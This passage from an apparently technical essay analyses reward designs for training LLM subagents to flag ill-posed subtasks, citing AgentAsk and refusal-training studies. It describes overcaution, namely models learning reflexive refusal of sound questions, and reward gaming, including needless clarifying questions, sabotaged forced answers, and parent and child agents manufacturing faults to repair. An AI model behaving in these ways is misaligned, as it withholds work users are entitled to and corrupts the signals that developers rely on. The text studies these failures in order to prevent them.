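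Shi and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refused sound problems, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from refusals. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on mathematics and found that its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%. Because all their answerable test questions were mathematical, these results don't show whether the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, as they conclude, or to refuse factual questions in general.

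Some of the labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's spoiled problems to be correctly made, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, partly because many of GPT-4o's problems still had answers. A model that says "I don't know" to one of those earns a point for reflexive refusal.

### How AgentAsk learns to ask

A child that must either answer or object can object to avoid answering. In AgentAsk, Lin and colleagues give that choice to a separate clarifier, which never has to answer the subtask. It labels each message with one of the four error types from their audit, or with "none", which lets the message through.

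At each handoff, the clarifier sees the message, the two agents' identities, their recent exchanges, and the user's question or the current subgoal. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent took the quarter as a share of the whole book and passed on "50 pages left". The clarifier asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the corrected message gave 60. The original problem was clear, so the clarifier caught a misreading here rather than an ill-posed subtask, though AgentAsk's results cover both.

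A stronger model first labels the handoffs in old logs with an error type or "none". Where a question is needed, it also writes the question and names the agent that should receive it. A small model, usually Qwen-3-4B, learns to imitate this output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the small model using rewards for each handoff and for the system's final answer.

The paper's two versions give quite different results. In the first, the small clarifier improved 17 of 20 combinations of agent framework and task set, with average gains of 0.50 to 0.76 percentage points per framework. In the later version, the average gains are 3.29 to 3.45 points. The largest reported gain, 4.69%, came from using GPT-5 as the clarifier instead of the small trained model. The small model added less than 10% to the cost, though in one case it made the system 19% slower.

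One comparison in the first version separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. On school mathematics problems, a framework scored 93.26% without a clarifier, 93.99% with a clarifier trained only by imitation, and 94.72% once the clarifier had also been trained by reinforcement learning. The clarifier added 5.3% to the cost after imitation alone and 4.2% after reinforcement learning. Using GPT-5 as the clarifier raised the score to 95.34% but added 38% to the cost.

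### A reward for needless questions

The reward for each handoff is meant to encourage questions that remove a problem. Let z be 1 if the clarifier asks and 0 if it stays silent, and let n be 1 if there is still a need for clarification at the next step and 0 if there isn't. The reward is

+1 if z = 1 and n = 0
−1 if z = 1 and n = 1
0 if z = 0

This reward doesn't depend on whether the question was needed. If the message was already sound and the clarifier asks anyway, there will probably be nothing to clarify at the next step either, so the needless question earns 1. If u is the chance that the next step needs clarification, any question earns 1 − 2u on average, which is positive whenever u is below one half. A useful question can also lose a point because an unrelated fault appears at the next step.

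Lin and colleagues subtract a penalty for frequent questions, −λ(c − 1), where c is the number of questions in a sliding window. The first question in a window carries no penalty. Their default settings are λ = 0.4 and a window of three. Suppose the reward above has a weight of 1 and every message is sound. A clarifier that asks at every handoff loses 0.8 to the penalty and earns 0.2 per message. Asking at one message in three earns 0.33 per message, and asking at two in three earns 0.4, the maximum. Even with λ = 0.8, the highest value they tested, a clarifier still earns a reward for asking one needless question in every three messages.

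The final-answer reward lowers the score of questions that lead the system to a wrong answer. But it doesn't discourage harmless ones, because training shares credit for a correct answer among all the handoffs. Another term penalises the clarifier for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, whose training labels include "none". The clarifier is also instructed not to ask when the missing value is obvious or makes no difference.

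Together these measures seem to have worked, because overhead fell during reinforcement learning, when the local reward alone would have increased it. But shorter questions also reduce overhead, so it is only a rough guide to how often the clarifier asks. Developers who used the same reward without a well-labelled imitation stage might get a clarifier that asks far too often.

### How false flags swamp true ones

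Sound subtasks usually far outnumber defective ones, so even a low rate of needless flags can fill a parent's workspace with false alarms. In the tree from the budget model, 12 of 120 subtasks are ill-posed. Suppose children detect 80% of them, which gives 9.6 true flags on average. If they also flag 5% of the 108 sound subtasks, there are 5.4 false flags, and the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

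9.6 / (9.6 + 5.4) = 64%

If the children flag 20% of sound subtasks, they raise 21.6 false flags and precision falls to 31%. They still detect as many defects as before, so a test containing only ill-posed subtasks would not show the change.

In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues trained a model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on factual questions beyond its knowledge, and it then abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems. Subcalls that abstained at that rate would flag about 99 of the 108 sound subtasks. Even if they also caught all 12 defective ones, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

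Developers therefore need to measure how often children flag sound subtasks and to use a training reward that depends on whether a flag was justified. They can provide such a reward in several ways.

### Paired twins

Developers can write each training subtask in two versions, one sound and one defective, that differ as little as possible. Shi and colleagues' spoiled problems replaced their originals in the training set, so a model could in principle learn to recognise o3-mini's editing style instead of the defect. If both versions appear, the child has to find the defect. At the depot, the two versions could have the same wording. "How much power did the 2019 charger upgrade add?" is sound if the site file records an upgrade and ill-posed if the developers remove the record.

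Training could pair a sound subtask with a flawed version of it, and give the subcall a point only if it answers the sound version correctly and flags the flawed one. A subcall that flags everything would then get no points. If it can't tell the two versions apart and flags each independently with probability x, its chance of getting the point is x(1 − x)p, which is at most a quarter. Here p is the chance that it answers the sound version correctly when it doesn't flag it.

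One weakness is that developers can plant only the defects they think of. Real parents' mistakes come from misunderstandings and may not look like a deleted number. Using twins also makes half of all subtasks ill-posed, which is unrealistic. If a warning sign indicates a 90% chance of a defect in that mixture, it indicates only a 50% chance when one subtask in ten is defective. Developers can correct for this by adding many ordinary subtasks, but each also needs a reliable label.

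### Paying for a better final answer

Another reward needs no labels on individual subtasks. The system runs the rest of the tree twice from the point where the child objected, once with the objection and once with a forced answer in its place. If the final answers score V₁ and V₀, and the objection adds C units of work at a price k per unit, the child earns

V₁ − V₀ − kC

Suppose correct advice to the council scores 1 and wrong advice scores 0. A child's reward for a flag is the change the flag makes to that score, minus a small penalty. If the child that was asked about the 2019 upgrade has to answer, it returns 800 kW and the council gets the wrong advice. If it flags the question instead and this leads to the right advice, it earns nearly the full point. A needless flag doesn't change the final answer, so it earns slightly less than zero. Early flags earn more than late ones because the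 penalty for them is smaller.

The comparison is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Suppose objecting raises the chance of a correct final answer from 70% to 80%. With independent runs, that gap reaches twice its standard error after about 150 pairs. Training can average over many different subtasks instead of repeating one, but the model will still learn slowly from objections that have only a small effect on the final answer.

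The reward also depends on luck and on the parent. A forced reply of "0 kW" about the upgrade would happen to lead to the right advice, so a correct flag would earn nothing. A flag sent to a parent that can't repair subtasks also earns nothing. If the child in training writes the forced answer itself, it can make its objections look valuable by writing terrible answers, so a fixed copy of the child from before training should write the forced answers.

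### Credit for repairs

Training could also require the child to name the defect, and give it credit only if the parent's next version of the subtask removes that defect. This rewards informative reasons, since a flag without a reason gives the parent nothing specific to fix. A separate call can check this by reading the old subtask, the stated reason and the new subtask, which takes fewer runs than comparing two final answers.

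AgentAsk's reward is a weak form of this, because it looks for a need after the question but not before it. Let n₀ be 1 if the original message needed clarification, and n₁ be 1 if a need remains afterwards. Paying

n₀ − n₁ − c

for a question, where c is a small charge, would give almost a full point for removing a need and a small loss for a needless question. The system would then have to estimate n₀ independently, since the clarifier would otherwise claim a need every time.

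A helpful parent can defeat the check by fixing subtasks that were not broken. Suppose a child flags "How much power can the depot's connection supply?" as ambiguous, and the parent adds "in kilowatts". The parent has removed the defect the child named, but that defect was never serious. To detect this, the harness can give the original wording to a few other children and see whether they answer it correctly.

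The rule also discourages flags that nobody can act on. If no file records a cable's rating, the parent can't produce a repaired subtask that asks for it, so the child gets no credit for a correct warning. Developers could count dropping a subtask as a repair, but then a parent that gives up easily would make every objection look justified.

### A limited allowance

The harness could instead limit the number of objections. If the whole tree can send only 15 flags, subcalls can't overwhelm their parents, even if they have learned to object too often. This limit doesn't require anyone to label subtasks or rerun any part of the tree.

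An allowance doesn't make the flags more accurate. If children wrongly flag 5% of sound subtasks, they raise 15 flags on average, 9.6 of them correct. At 20%, they raise about 31, and if the harness accepts 15 of these at random, only 4.6 of those 15 are correct on average. The harness could choose better if each flag came with an estimate of how likely the defect was, but children would then learn to exaggerate unless the reward also depended on the estimate's accuracy.

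When calls share a limited allowance of flags, a subcall with limited context can't tell whether another call needs a flag more. If one parent call writes several bad subtasks, the subcalls that flag them may also use up the allowance before subcalls elsewhere can object. An allowance therefore works best as a safeguard alongside a reward that distinguishes good objections from bad ones.

### Copying objections and learning them

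Ought's plan is to record people's deliberation and train a machine to imitate it. A model trained this way tends to copy how often its demonstrators objected as well as how they objected. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct answers, with no examples of abstention, reduced abstention almost to zero. People often let ambiguity pass, as the Minecraft builders did, so a subcall trained on their records would learn to do the same.

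Adding examples of objections corrects how often a model objects more easily than it corrects which subtasks it objects to. A worker may flag a question because they don't recognise a term that the model can interpret. The training example includes the question and the flag but not the gap in the worker's knowledge, so the model may learn to object to similar questions that it could answer. Conversely, a worker who answers using knowledge the model lacks trains it to guess.

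Labels based on the model's own knowledge don't entirely solve this. The model that abstained on 91.3% of mathematics problems had been trained on such labels for factual questions. It answered 2.4% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-value reward on the same kind of factual questions abstained on 2.7% of the mathematics problems and answered 84.6% correctly. Another form of imitation, which used the model's own chains of reasoning as examples, also avoided the collapse, with 0.9% abstention and 79.5% correct. The danger may therefore lie more in training a model to write "I don't know" without any reasoning that leads to it than in imitation itself.

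Reinforcement learning can correct a demonstrator's rate of objection because it scores the consequences of each return. If the reward allows it, it can also settle on a rate no demonstrator would have chosen, such as flagging everything. Lin and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that imitation cannot teach a model when not to ask, since their own examples include handoffs labelled "none". However, those labels record only a stronger model's opinion, not what happened after a question. It is sensible to establish reasonable behaviour with imitation and then adjust it with reinforcement, as they did, because a bad reward then has less opportunity to distort the behaviour.

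### Parents and children that adapt to each other

All these rewards become harder to use if developers train the parent and child together, because each one's best behaviour then depends on what the other has learned so far. OPOD trains only the parent and AgentAsk trains only the clarifier, with the other models kept fixed.

A child's flags become less precise as the parent learns to write clearer subtasks. Suppose the share of ill-posed subtasks falls from 10% to 2%, while the child still detects 80% of them and flags 5% of sound subtasks. The precision of its flags then falls from 64% to 25%. To get back to 64%, the child would have to flag only about 0.9% of sound subtasks, and a reward based on the old mixture of sound and ill-posed subtasks would not teach it to do that.

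The parent may respond by ignoring flags. Under the break-even rule, a flag from the lowest level is worth handling only if precision is above 50%. If the only goal is to save work, the parent should handle these flags at 64% precision but not at 31% or 25%. Once it ignores them, the child gains nothing by objecting and learns to stop. The parent then loses the flags that would have warned it when its subtasks got worse again.

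A parent that loses reward for every objection may also learn to write useless subtasks that no child could object to, such as "How many buses can park at the depot?" Or it could copy everything it knows into every subtask, which prevents missing inputs but gives up the limit on each child's context. To discourage both, the parent's reward should depend on the final answer and the total budget as well as the number of objections.

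If parent and child share the credit for repairs, they may get the most reward by creating problems to repair. For example, the parent asks for "the depot's capacity", the child asks which capacity, the parent replies, and both are rewarded for fixing a fault that the parent could have avoided. This can happen without planning, because training reinforces any exchange that increases reward. The parent's only reward for repairing its own mistakes should therefore be its share of the reward for a better final answer.

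Labels can also drift in meaning. If a parent always sends subtasks marked "ambiguous" to a stronger child, its children may learn to use that label for hard questions. The parent and children could work well together but fail when either is paired with a different model.

Developers can limit these effects by training one side at a time and by pairing each child with several parents, including older versions. They can also test the child regularly on a fixed set of twins kept out of training. Whatever its current parent has learned to reward, a child that flags fewer defective twins than before has become less willing or less able to object, and one that flags more sound twins is moving towards reflexive refusal.
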